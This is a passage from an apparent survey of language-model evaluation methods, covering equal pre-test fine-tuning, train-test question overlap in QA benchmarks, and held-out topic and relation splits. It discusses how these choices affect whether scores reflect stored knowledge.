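Chance-level scores were especially misleading. The older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining, but after 64,000 practice questions they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth of the computation. The weaker models had presumably stored some of the relevant facts already but could not use them to pick a letter. The original test prompt included five worked examples, so a few examples are evidently not always enough to teach a format. In Elazar and colleagues' WinoGrande experiments,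 too, much of the early gain in pair scores came within the first few hundred training questions.

Practice with one question format doesn't always prepare a model for another. Nearly all the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten, so the models had little practice with the later letters. A significant gap remained on MMLU-Pro until the researchers removed six wrong options from each question. The method assumes that every model has had enough practice that more would make no difference, and that assumption probably failed here.

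### Do the rankings agree afterwards?

If unequal practice distorts the comparison of models, equal practice should make different benchmarks rank them more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks, including WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training split, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and scored each one on the matching test split.

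They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of models and compares how often two benchmarks put the pair in the same order with how often they disagree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ordered about 88% of model pairs the same way, up from 76%. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement rose most for NQ-Open, a test of open factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning gave an average agreement of only 0.61.

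Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted newly published text before any fine-tuning, and these results predicted the later benchmark rankings well (τ = 0.78). The rankings therefore reflect something the models acquired in pretraining, not just an order imposed by fine-tuning.

It is less clear that this something is knowledge. When models were given equal training, benchmarks of medicine, grammar and everyday reasoning all ranked them in much the same way, and a single factor that rises with pretraining computation accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Larger models know more, but they are also better at most other things, perhaps including learning a benchmark's shortcuts. The benchmarks agreed much less on how to rank models of similar size. For models with seven to eight billion parameters, equal training raised the agreement only from 0.19 to 0.28. Train-before-test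 therefore ranks large and small models fairly consistently, but it is much less help in deciding which of two similarly sized models knows more.

The method could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, testing models after equal training produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. But outsiders can only fine-tune a model if its developer lets them, and some commercial developers don't make this easy. Many benchmarks also no longer come with training questions.

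### Practice from a single labelled question

The choice of training questions can greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Comparing models after such training therefore partly measures how well the chosen examples suit each model.

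Their alternative needs only one labelled question. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

1. The researchers pick one question with a known answer. The model answers it many times, and they reward the correct attempts. This teaches the model what an acceptable answer looks like.
2. The model then answers the test questions, 32 times each, without access to the right answers. The researchers treat its most common answer to each question as correct and reward the attempts that match it.
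3. They score the trained model on the test questions.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 14 of 32 attempts and divides the rest among several wrong answers. The right answer is the most common one, and training makes the model give it more consistently. If the most common answer is wrong, the same training can make the model stop giving the right one. A test of stored knowledge requires that training not supply facts the model never produces, and this training cannot supply them.

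Training on the test questions could inflate a model's score, even without the answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and found that they scored almost the same on both halves. Changing the labelled question moved the result by less than a point.

The method had its most striking effect on claims about reasoning. Published fine-tuned variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, had reported scores that were on average 27 points above the base model's. After Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the variants the same two-step training, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the variants. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept its advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in task familiarity, but that learning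 from a stronger model can add lasting ability.

Some of the 27 points may come from differences in testing. The first comparison uses scores from the original papers, and the second uses Wang and Heckel's own prompts and limits on answer length. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, the base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, but the fine-tuned variant fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. Many of the variants also improved through reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the two-step method gives the base model roughly the same training. The result shows that the gains are easy to reproduce, but it is harder to say whether the training uncovered an existing ability or quickly built a new one.

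All of this concerns problems where a model can work towards the answer. Extra practice does not help a model work out a name or a date that it never stored. Wang and Heckel come closest to testing knowledge with a benchmark of hospital cases, in which the model names the diagnosis from a patient's history and test results. The score of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and that of a medical version of Gemma with four billion parameters rose from 69.4% to 86%. The single labelled case cannot have taught them much medicine, so their low initial scores must have understated what they could do. Still, the case notes supply most of the evidence, and the models must apply medical knowledge as well as recall it.

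The method can also fail on the same benchmark. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled case and trained another small model only on its own majority answers, the trained model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. It received nearly the full reward because its answers agreed with each other, but only 25% were right.

### Equal practice can teach everyone the same shortcut

Train-before-test was designed to make comparisons fair, and a fair comparison can still overstate what every model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and on the others picks the right option with probability p. Its expected score is

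k + (1 − k) · p

With four options and no cues, p is 0.25, and a model that knows half the answers scores 62.5%. If the right option tends to be the longest, a model that has learned this might get 40% of the unknown questions right, which would raise its score to 70% without any new knowledge. It would then lead an equally knowledgeable model that hasn't learned the cue by 7.5 points. Training both models equally on questions with the cue would remove the lead by bringing both to 70%, but a tester who corrects for ordinary guessing would then conclude that each knows 60% of the answers rather than 50%.

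Even the comparison between models is reliable only if they all learn the cue equally well. If larger models learn it faster, equal training removes one difference between the models but adds another in how well they have learned the cue.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning has such effects. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned a series of models at different stages of pretraining. As in the experiments with MMLU above, scores began to rise above chance in weaker models than without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also raised the scores of models below that point, and Snell and colleagues believe this was largely because the models learned trivial features of the fine-tuning data. MMLU has no formal training split, so they trained the models on its test questions and scored them on its validation questions. The two sets come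 from the same source, so any cue they share would have helped the models.

Practice questions that are more like the test therefore prepare models better, but may teach them more of the answers. The MMLU practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while the test covers general knowledge. This mismatch is partly an advantage for measuring knowledge, though Wang and Heckel count it as a defect. A question about a supplied passage lets a model practise choosing a letter but teaches it few of the facts needed for MMLU, and the gap between newer and older models closed despite the mismatch. However, the less the practice resembles the test, the greater the risk that some models remain unprepared, as happened with MMLU-Pro's ten answer options.

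Designers can also limit practice by keeping the training split small, as in 20Q, a benchmark based on the game Twenty Questions. A benchmark's own full training split, which Zhang and colleagues used (up to 50,000 questions), offers the practice closest to the test, but it is also the most likely to contain some of the test answers.

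## How much of a test set can be answered by remembering the training set?

A training split can contain the answer to a test question without containing an exact copy of the question, because people often ask the same thing in different words. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often this happens in three benchmarks of short factual questions, all with random splits and no exact duplicates. Natural Questions comes from Google searches, WebQuestions from Google search suggestions, and TriviaQA from trivia websites. The systems in the study are now outdated, but researchers still train and test new ones on these benchmarks.

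### Counting the repeats

Lewis and colleagues used a program to check whether any accepted answer to a test question was also an accepted answer in the training split, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. This was true of 57.9% of test questions in WebQuestions, 63.6% in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA. TriviaQA's figure is high partly because that dataset accepts an average of 13.7 answers per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions.

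A test answer that also appears in the training set doesn't help a system much by itself. "David Bowie" is the answer to many trivia questions, and a system that has learned the name still has to work out which questions it answers.

Repeated questions are more serious and harder to find automatically, so Lewis and colleagues looked for them by hand. They took 1,000 random questions from each test set. For each one, an expert looked through up to 50 training questions with a similar answer and marked any that asked the same thing. At least one did for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. On 100 questions that two people labelled, they agreed 93% of the time. These are some of the pairs:

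| Benchmark | Test question | Answer | Training question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | where are the cones in the eye located | retina | where are cone cells located in the eye |
| Natural Questions | who led the conquest of the incas in south america | Francisco Pizarro | conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru |
| TriviaQA | What is measured by a Hygrometer? | humidity | what does a hygrometer measure? |
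| WebQuestions | when's the last time the mets won the world series? | 1986 World Series | when did the mets win the pennant? |

Most repeats are near-copies. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and 5 required more. A few pairs are labelled as repeats even though their meanings differ slightly. For instance, winning the pennant, which is the league title, is not the same as winning the World Series, and the Mets have won the pennant in years when they lost the Series.

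### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then divided each test set into three subsets. In Natural Questions, the approximate shares are:

- repeated questions, which the training split also asks: 32.5%
- new questions with a known answer, one that occurs in the training split: 31.1% (63.6 − 32.5)
- new questions with a new answer: 36.4%

The table gives the percentage of answers in Natural Questions that exactly matched an accepted one.

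| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages and writes an answer based on them. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and BART, a much smaller one from Facebook, are fine-tuned on the training questions and answer closed-book, without retrieving any text. The nearest-neighbour system finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its answer. It can only return answers that appear in the training split, so it must score zero in the last column.

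The total score is the sum of each subset's share times the score on it. For BART this gives

0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 = 21.97 + 3.17 + 0.29 = 25.43

which is close to the reported 26.5, given that the shares are estimates. Repeated questions therefore supply about 86% of BART's points. The same calculation gives 71% for T5-11B and 46% for FiD.

A system that looks up the closest training question and returns its answer gets a quarter of the test questions taken from Google searches right, the same total as BART. On TriviaQA it beats BART by 28.9% to 26.7%. BART's total alone therefore doesn't show that it knows the answers. This baseline takes little compute, and a fine-tuned model should at least beat it before anyone claims that the model has shown knowledge of its own.

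The nearest-neighbour method can also produce competitive small systems. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on new questions collected in the same way as Natural Questions. A system that returned the answer to the most similar stored question won two tracks on automatic scoring, one for systems under 500 megabytes and one for the smallest system to reach 25% accuracy. Its developers used a program to generate many more questions and answers from Wikipedia, so its store went far beyond the training split. With a large enough store of this kind, remembering questions differs little from storing facts.

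### What BART knew but could not say

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, examined BART's answers to WebQuestions. Of its 609 correct answers, 604 occurred in the training split, and the other five combined words from training answers and the question. BART answered 88.5% of the questions with an answer from the training split, although only 59.3% of the right answers occurred there, so fine-tuning had apparently trained it to select from the training answers.

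They also turned SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, into a closed-book test by removing the passages. Only about 1% of its test questions repeat a training question, and BART got 1.5% right, compared with 23 to 30% on the other three benchmarks. Low overlap is probably not the only reason for the low score. Crowdworkers wrote each SQuAD question about a particular passage, and as Min and colleagues point out, such questions may not make sense without the passage.

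BART may have had relevant facts and still failed on new questions. Wang and colleagues gave BART extra training on small sets of SQuAD passages, then hid the answers in the text and asked it to restore them. With 547 passages, it restored 66% of the hidden answers, but after fine-tuning on questions about such passages, it still failed most of the test questions. Fine-tuning could also damage the facts it had stored. So a low score on new questions can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, cannot use it to answer a question, or lost some of it while learning the task.

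### How a total can mislead developers

*PAQ* (2021) introduces a collection of 65 million questions and answers that a program generated from Wikipedia. Training BART on PAQ as well as Natural Questions raised its score on new questions with new answers from 0.8% to 9.4%. Fine-tuning it once more on Natural Questions alone then raised its total score but lowered its score on new questions.

| BART trained on PAQ and Natural Questions | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer |
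|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final fine-tuning | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| After it | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |

The whole gain in the last step came from repeated questions, and the model got worse at everything it could not have remembered from the training split. A developer who watched only the total would have missed that decline. A question labelled "new" is also new only relative to the benchmark's own training split. The labels do not cover other training data, including pretraining text, and about 9% of the Natural Questions test questions occur word for word in PAQ.

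Subset scores can also reveal knowledge. On WebQuestions, T5-11B correctly answered 22.0% of the new questions with new answers without looking anything up, while two systems that searched Wikipedia got 21.1% and 22.2%. T5-11B had also trained on the development questions, which Lewis and colleagues left out of their overlap counts, so a few of these answers may have appeared there. That can hardly explain the whole score, and the rest must come largely from pretraining.

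These results complicate the equal-practice method too. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the training split, agreement with other benchmarks' rankings rose most for NQ-Open, the open version of Natural Questions. Equal fine-tuning gives every model access to the same repeated questions, but models may differ in how well they remember them. T5-11B got more of the repeated questions right than FiD (77.2% against 71.3%) but did far worse on the new ones. Some of the increased agreement between benchmarks might therefore reflect how well large models memorise.

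### How much of the fall is due to memory?

Memory does not explain the whole drop from repeated to new questions. Countries, small numbers and famous people are the answers to many questions, so they are likely to appear in both the training and test sets. Lewis and colleagues note that the new answers therefore include fewer of them and tend to concern rarer things. FiD, which can look up any answer, still did 14 points worse on new questions with new answers than on new questions whose answers appeared in training.

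Closed-book models are much less accurate on questions whose answers appear rarely in their pretraining data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compares accuracy on TriviaQA with the number of relevant documents in that data. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When a model was retrained without the relevant documents for some questions, accuracy dropped most on questions that had originally had many. The documents themselves therefore seem to improve accuracy, rather than common questions just being easier in some other way.

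A test question can be new because it mentions something absent from the training questions or because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*. On Natural Questions, FiD correctly answered 47.7% of the questions that mentioned something new, but only 40.0% of those that recombined familiar parts. When Liu and colleagues replaced unfamiliar names with familiar ones in 100 questions and their passages, 73% of FiD's answers stayed the same, so the names were not the main difficulty.

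Familiar subjects can make a question harder. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered 2.2 million, the number of farms, instead of 3.2 million. Wikipedia has so much about the USA that a search returns many plausible wrong answers. Many questions about common subjects are also ambiguous.

Testing a system that never trained on the benchmark would help to separate difficulty from memory. Suppose it gets 45% of repeated questions right and 25% of new ones, while a fine-tuned system gets 75% and 30%. The first system has a gap of 20 points even though it could not have memorised the training split. The fine-tuned system's gap is 45 points, so about 25 of those would be due to memory, assuming that both systems find the same questions hard for the same reasons. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) reports scores on questions with new answers for a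 related purpose, to reduce the advantage of systems that trained on the benchmark over those that did not.

### Overlap in long answers

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports even more repetition in ELI5, a benchmark of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that systems answer with a paragraph. ELI5's designers had tried to keep similar questions out of different splits by comparing their words. Krishna and colleagues used a neural network to find the seven most similar training questions for each of 300 development questions. Crowdworkers judged that at least one of the seven asked roughly the same thing for 81% of the development questions. The crowdworkers agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier found repeats for 46% of the same questions, though it often missed valid paraphrases.

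Copying the longest answer from those seven training questions scored 21.1 on the development questions, while two earlier systems that searched Wikipedia scored 16.1 and 18.5. The score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. It is a poor guide to quality, since repeating the question five times scored 20.0. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4 and answers written by people scored 21.2, but human judges preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

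Because ROUGE-L is such a weak measure, comparing scores by subset does not help much. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.3 on questions that the crowdworkers had marked as repeated and 24.8 on the rest. The system may not have benefited from the repeats, or ROUGE-L may be unable to detect the benefit.

### Checks in newer work

Developers of search agents, models that can run several searches before answering, still train on Natural Questions. *Search-R1* (2025) trained an agent on the combined training splits of Natural Questions and another benchmark, HotpotQA, and tested it on seven benchmarks, including those two. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) follows the same procedure.

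*Dr. Free* (2026) counts the test questions that repeat a question in Search-R1's training data. A test question counts as a repeat if it shares an accepted answer with a training question and the two have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6, meaning that at least 60% of the different words found in either question appear in both. Only 1,108 of 51,713 test questions (2.1%) were repeats, and 14 were identical to a training question.

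That is far below the third that Lewis and colleagues found, but most of the 51,713 questions come from benchmarks that Search-R1 did not train on. The count is not broken down by benchmark. If all 1,108 were in Natural Questions, they would make up 31% of its 3,610 test questions.

Counting shared words also misses real repeats. The two questions about cone cells share six of nine different words, a similarity of 0.67, and would be flagged. The two about the conquest of the Incas share only "who", "the" and "in", three words of fourteen, and would be missed. The test can wrongly flag pairs too. Of the 25 it flagged in Dr. Free's generated training data, only four asked for the same fact.

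A system can exploit repeated answers more easily in multiple-choice tests, because it is given the candidate answers. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports that 134,416 training questions have only 65,649 different answers. A model can therefore beat chance by choosing options that were often right in training, regardless of the question.

Other recent checks show why an overlap rate should be reported with scores. For *FlexiSLM* (2026), a model that works with speech, developers found that 20% of the questions in one test set and 36% in another had exact copies in the training data, which is contamination rather than overlap. When they removed the copied questions, most of the systems they compared scored lower, probably because those questions covered common facts that are easy for any model. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026),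 researchers built medical questions from chains of linked facts. Their model got 82.0% right when the training questions shared none of the links and 78.4% when they contained a full chain of three. This is mildly reassuring, although only 1% of test questions were in the second group.

### Splitting the questions again

Deleting test questions that repeat training questions is simple, but it can leave too few. Krishna and colleagues had people check 300 development questions, and only 53 had no repeat in the training set. They advise designers to pool all the questions and split them again, with people checking the paraphrases that a program finds.

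*GooAQ* (2021), a collection of three million Google questions, chose its test questions first and then selected the training questions that shared the fewest words with them. The collection was large enough to leave out the most similar questions, but a filter based on shared words can still let through pairs like the one about the Incas. Krishna and colleagues also suggest holding out whole subjects, such as keeping all questions about sport out of the training split.

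## Does keeping topics apart between splits force a system to use knowledge?

Holding out whole subjects, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, goes further than deleting repeated questions. If the training split has no questions about rivers, a system can't answer a test question about rivers by recalling what it learned about them from that split. Designers have held out concepts, relations and patterns of answers, but this has not always worked as they expected.

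### A separated split that was easier

Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts in a fixed form, such as (gambler, capable of, lose money). They took a source concept, such as "river", and three target concepts with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", all places along a river. A crowdworker then wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different target as its only right answer. One asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup (waterfall), and another where you could watch the water fall without getting wet (bridge). Each question offers all three targets as options, plus two more wrong options, one from ConceptNet and one the worker made up. The benchmark leaves out about a quarter of the questions the workers wrote.

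Talmor and colleagues split the questions in two ways, each time with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. One split was random, and the other kept all questions about a source concept in the same set. The random split was harder for models that trained on the questions, although the overlap that Lewis and colleagues found in random splits would lead one to expect it to be easier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 20%.

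| | Random split | Separate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 55.9 | 63.6 |
| GPT (OpenAI's first, from 2018) | 45.5 | 55.5 |
| Average of all ten trained models | 33.7 | 39.3 |
| Same ten models, random wrong options | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Average of four models without training on the questions | 25.7 | 25.6 |

They hypothesise that memory misleads the models. A model that has memorised a link between "river" and "waterfall" will tend to choose "waterfall" again when the right answer is "bridge". The last two rows of the table support this. The untrained models did equally well on both splits, so the questions were probably about equally hard, although these models scored too close to chance to be a sensitive check. The row with random wrong options is stronger evidence. In that easier version, "waterfall" is no longer an option in the bridge question, so the memorised link can do little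 harm, and the average gap shrinks from 5.6 points to 0.8.

Overlap can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Memorizing training answers helped in the benchmarks that Lewis and colleagues studied, where a repeated question had the same answer, but it hurt in CommonsenseQA, where the questions about one concept have different answers by design. Talmor and colleagues made the random split the main one because it was harder, but some of the extra difficulty does not come from a lack of knowledge. A model may have learned that people can stand on bridges and still choose the answer it memorized in training.

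A cleverer system could use the same design to answer correctly without knowing anything about rivers. Each of the other two river questions has an 80% chance of landing in the training split, so both do for up to 64% of test questions (fewer in practice, because some questions were discarded). The system could then rule out the two targets that were right in training and choose the third, which it would have seen as a wrong option in both questions.

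The split with separate concepts prevents this trick, but it isn't very strict. ConceptNet treats "person", "people" and "human" as different concepts, and they are the three most common source concepts in the benchmark. So a training question about a person and a test question about people can count as separate. The split also doesn't separate relations, and 47% of the questions come from the same relation, where things are located.

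### Near-copies under different labels

The official split of the successor benchmark, *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022), keeps topics apart. Players of an online game wrote yes/no questions to fool a language model, and earned extra points for using a given topic word. Of the 14,343 questions, 9,282 are for training, 2,544 for development and 2,517 for testing. No topic word from the training split serves as a topic in the other two.

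De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *20Q*, used a program that compares sentences by meaning to find the most similar pairs across the training and test splits. They did the same for Com2Sense, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about everyday situations, whose designers, they say, took no special care over the split. These are some of the pairs:

| Benchmark | Test split | Training split |
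|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | an electron holds a positive charge and | an electron holds a positive charge |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | happy meals almost always come with a toy | most happy meals include a toy |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | someone of the male gender cannot give birth | an adult male cannot give birth |
| Com2Sense | if it is dark outside, opening the blinds will help you see | the same statement with "will not help" |
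| Com2Sense | a fork is more suitable for eating soup than a spoon | the same statement with "fork" and "spoon" swapped and "might be" for "is" |

The topic label in CommonsenseQA 2.0 is only the word the player was given, and most questions are about more than one thing. De Bruyn and colleagues cite a question about whether an uncle must have a brother or sister, which has the topic "uncle" but could just as well have "brother". The two electron questions may be in different splits because one player was given "electron" and another "charge".

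Com2Sense's designers doubled the number of statements by changing a few words in each one to flip the answer, and the two versions could end up in different splits. A system would then get the test version wrong by copying the answer from the training version, but right by reversing that answer. De Bruyn and colleagues also found three exact duplicates.

They list only the fifteen most similar pairs for each benchmark and don't count how many test questions have a near-copy. Their examples prove that some near-copies appear across splits, but not that there are enough to raise scores much. The best fine-tuned model in the CommonsenseQA 2.0 paper got 70.2% of test questions right, compared with 94.1% for people and about 50% for guessing, so it can't have had an answer to copy for most of them.

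### Three checks for overlap

De Bruyn and colleagues built a benchmark, 20Q, to avoid such leaks. They collected 78,890 questions that people had asked in games of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it. After cleaning, 51,809 remained. Since the questioners don't know the topic, they call it "it", as in "Can we eat it?" The question and the topic, such as a ball, are therefore separate pieces of text, and designers can hold out both.

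The training split has only 815 of them, on 707 topics, because its purpose is to teach the game rather than facts. A question could enter the test split only if it passed three checks:

1. Neither the question nor its topic matches one in the training split after a program removes filler words and word endings.
2. The topic is not a synonym of any training topic in WordNet, a database of English words and their relations.
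3. Neither the question nor the topic is too similar in meaning to any in the training split. Neural networks turn each text into a list of numbers, and the limit is a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

De Bruyn and colleagues kept the first 2,500 of the 4,201 questions that passed, to save money. The most similar remaining pairs of test and training questions are related but not equivalent. One test question is whether a window is see-through, and a similar training question is whether a curtain covers a window. But another pair is whether a fly is a bug, in the test set, and whether an insect has antennae, in the training set. Because facts about the world are connected, no threshold can remove every training question that might help a little.

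They tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in three ways: zero-shot, with four worked examples in the prompt, and after one pass of fine-tuning over the 815 training questions. They scored the answers with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and R is the share of questions with the answer "yes" that the model gets right. The table gives F1 in per cent.

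| Parameters | Zero-shot | Four examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 58.5 | 54.5 | 66.4 |
| 13 billion | 59.7 | 48.9 | 74.5 |
| 175 billion | 61.1 | 67.1 | 82.5 |

The paper doesn't give the baseline needed to interpret these numbers. The right answer is "yes" for 42% of the test questions, so a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.42, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 59%. All four models scored within two points of that when tested zero-shot. A tester who looked only at those zero-shot scores would have concluded that even the largest model knew almost nothing about balls, pens and satellites.

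Fine-tuning raised the largest model's score by more than 21 points. De Bruyn and colleagues conclude that the model already had the knowledge and learned only how to use it in the game. Keeping the topics apart makes that conclusion convincing here, because the model can't have learned much about the test topics from 815 answers about other things.

Their other conclusion, that larger models know more, is probably true but less well supported. It assumes that one pass over 815 questions was enough training for models of every size. The smallest model didn't improve, which could mean that it lacked the facts or that it never learned how to do the task. As in the comparisons of older and newer models on MMLU, we can't tell which from a score at the level of guessing.

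De Bruyn and colleagues also looked at how often each topic occurs in pretraining text. GPT-3's pretraining text is not public, so they used another large web collection instead, and estimated frequency from how easily an older model, GPT-2, could predict the topic word. The probability that the models assigned to the right answer varied more for the rarest quarter of topics than for the other three quarters, especially with the 13-billion-parameter model. This is evidence that models are erratic on rare topics. It is weaker evidence that models know less about rare topics on average, though the study of BLOOM and TriviaQA suggests that they do.

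### Holding out relations

*QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) keeps relations apart between splits instead of topics. Each question has at least five right answers, such as the players that a basketball team drafted. A program generated most of the questions from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. The researchers randomly divided 135 relations, such as "received the award" and "drafted by", into two halves, one for training and one for development and testing. They wanted models to learn from the 61,911 training questions how to give many answers, without memorising how particular relations appear in text.

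One of their comparisons suggests that this worked. They gave a model Wikipedia passages from a simple word-matching search and had it extract the answers. Its average F1 was 20.8% after training on Natural Questions, where a question usually has one answer, and 31.0% after training on QAMPARI. The test relations were largely new to the model and the search was the same in both cases, so most of the ten-point gain must come from learning the task.

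Without passages, a fine-tuned T5 model with three billion parameters scored 2.6%. Amouyal and colleagues attribute the low score to the relation split, which is plausible, but they didn't train the same model on a random split for comparison. The questions are also hard for a model of that size. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a much stronger model, scored 13.8% from memory without training on the benchmark.

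*KoRC* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares scores on seen and unseen test questions. A model reads a document that hides the name of something, such as a country, and answers a question that needs a fact about it from outside the document, such as the country's official language. A test question counts as seen if the training split asks for the same kind of fact about the same thing, and as unseen otherwise. After fine-tuning, Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 65.8% on seen questions and 37.2% on unseen ones. A system that used a database of facts dropped further, from 68.3% to 28.9%.

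Unseen questions might be harder, which made the overlap studies difficult to interpret. This comparison, however, includes models that never trained on the questions. GPT-3 scored 22.2% on seen questions and 30.2% on unseen ones, and another prompted model showed the same pattern. The unseen questions were therefore no harder for these models, so most of Flan-T5-XXL's drop of nearly 29 points is probably due to memory.

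The comparison isn't perfect, because the prompts included training questions similar to the test question as worked examples. Yao and colleagues think the prompted models did worse on seen questions because they copied answers from these examples. But a training question about the same thing and the same relation should have the same answer, so copying it would help. Their explanation works only if the closest example was often a different question with similar wording.

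What counts as separate also depends on what the designers want to test. The main text of *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* describes strictly separating training and test questions, both by entity (such as a disease or drug) and by chain of facts. But according to the appendix, the researchers deliberately let single entities and facts recur, and most test questions share at least one fact with the training split. They wanted to know whether a model can combine facts in new ways, so it makes sense to teach some of the facts first. The same split would be a poor test of whether the model knew those facts before training.

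### Choosing a version when the splits differ

A split can also keep the same topics in training and testing but change how often each answer is right. The best-known example, VQA-CP, comes from visual question answering, where a system answers questions about pictures. With a random split, a model can do fairly well by answering "2" to "how many" and "white" to "what color" without looking closely at the picture. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore rearranged two benchmarks. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in testing. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions occurred in training. In the first version of VQA-CP, according to *AdaVQA* (2021), 1 and 3 make up about half the training answers to "how many", while 2 and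 4 make up around 75% of the test answers.

In the second version, a program that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scored 8.8%, down from 32.1% on the original benchmark. The strongest existing model fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. It had clearly relied on which answers were common in training, but it had also used the pictures, since a model given only the questions scored 16.0%. As with the memorised links in CommonsenseQA, a strong pattern learned in training can make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right.

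Agrawal and colleagues provided only a training and a test split. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that almost all later developers had used the test split to choose between versions of their methods. Most of the methods also exploited, directly or indirectly, the fact that the splits were made so that an answer common in training is likely to be rare in the test.

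Teney and colleagues wrote a program that never looks at the picture. It recognises the question's opening words and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It got 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, while the best published methods in their comparison got 72.8% and 31.1%. On questions held back from the training split, the same program got 55.4% and 11.1%. Like the elimination trick in CommonsenseQA, it works because the training answers show which test answers are unlikely.

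Choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the test split made the problem worse. Teney and colleagues penalized a model during training for answering correctly when the question came with a random picture, and they varied the strength of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at two strengths.

| | Weaker penalty (5) | Stronger penalty (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Test split, all questions | 51.2 | 55.4 |
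| Test split, yes/no | 75.1 | 83.9 |
| Test split, numbers | 24.3 | 41.6 |
| Test split, other answers | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Questions held back from training | 59.3 | 54.2 |

A developer who goes by the total test score will choose the stronger penalty, even though it does better only on yes/no and number questions, where reversing the training frequencies helps, and does worse on everything else. Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing on the test split did little harm on ordinary benchmarks, but that finding doesn't apply when the test split differs from the training split by a known rule, because the settings that suit one split may be quite wrong for the other.

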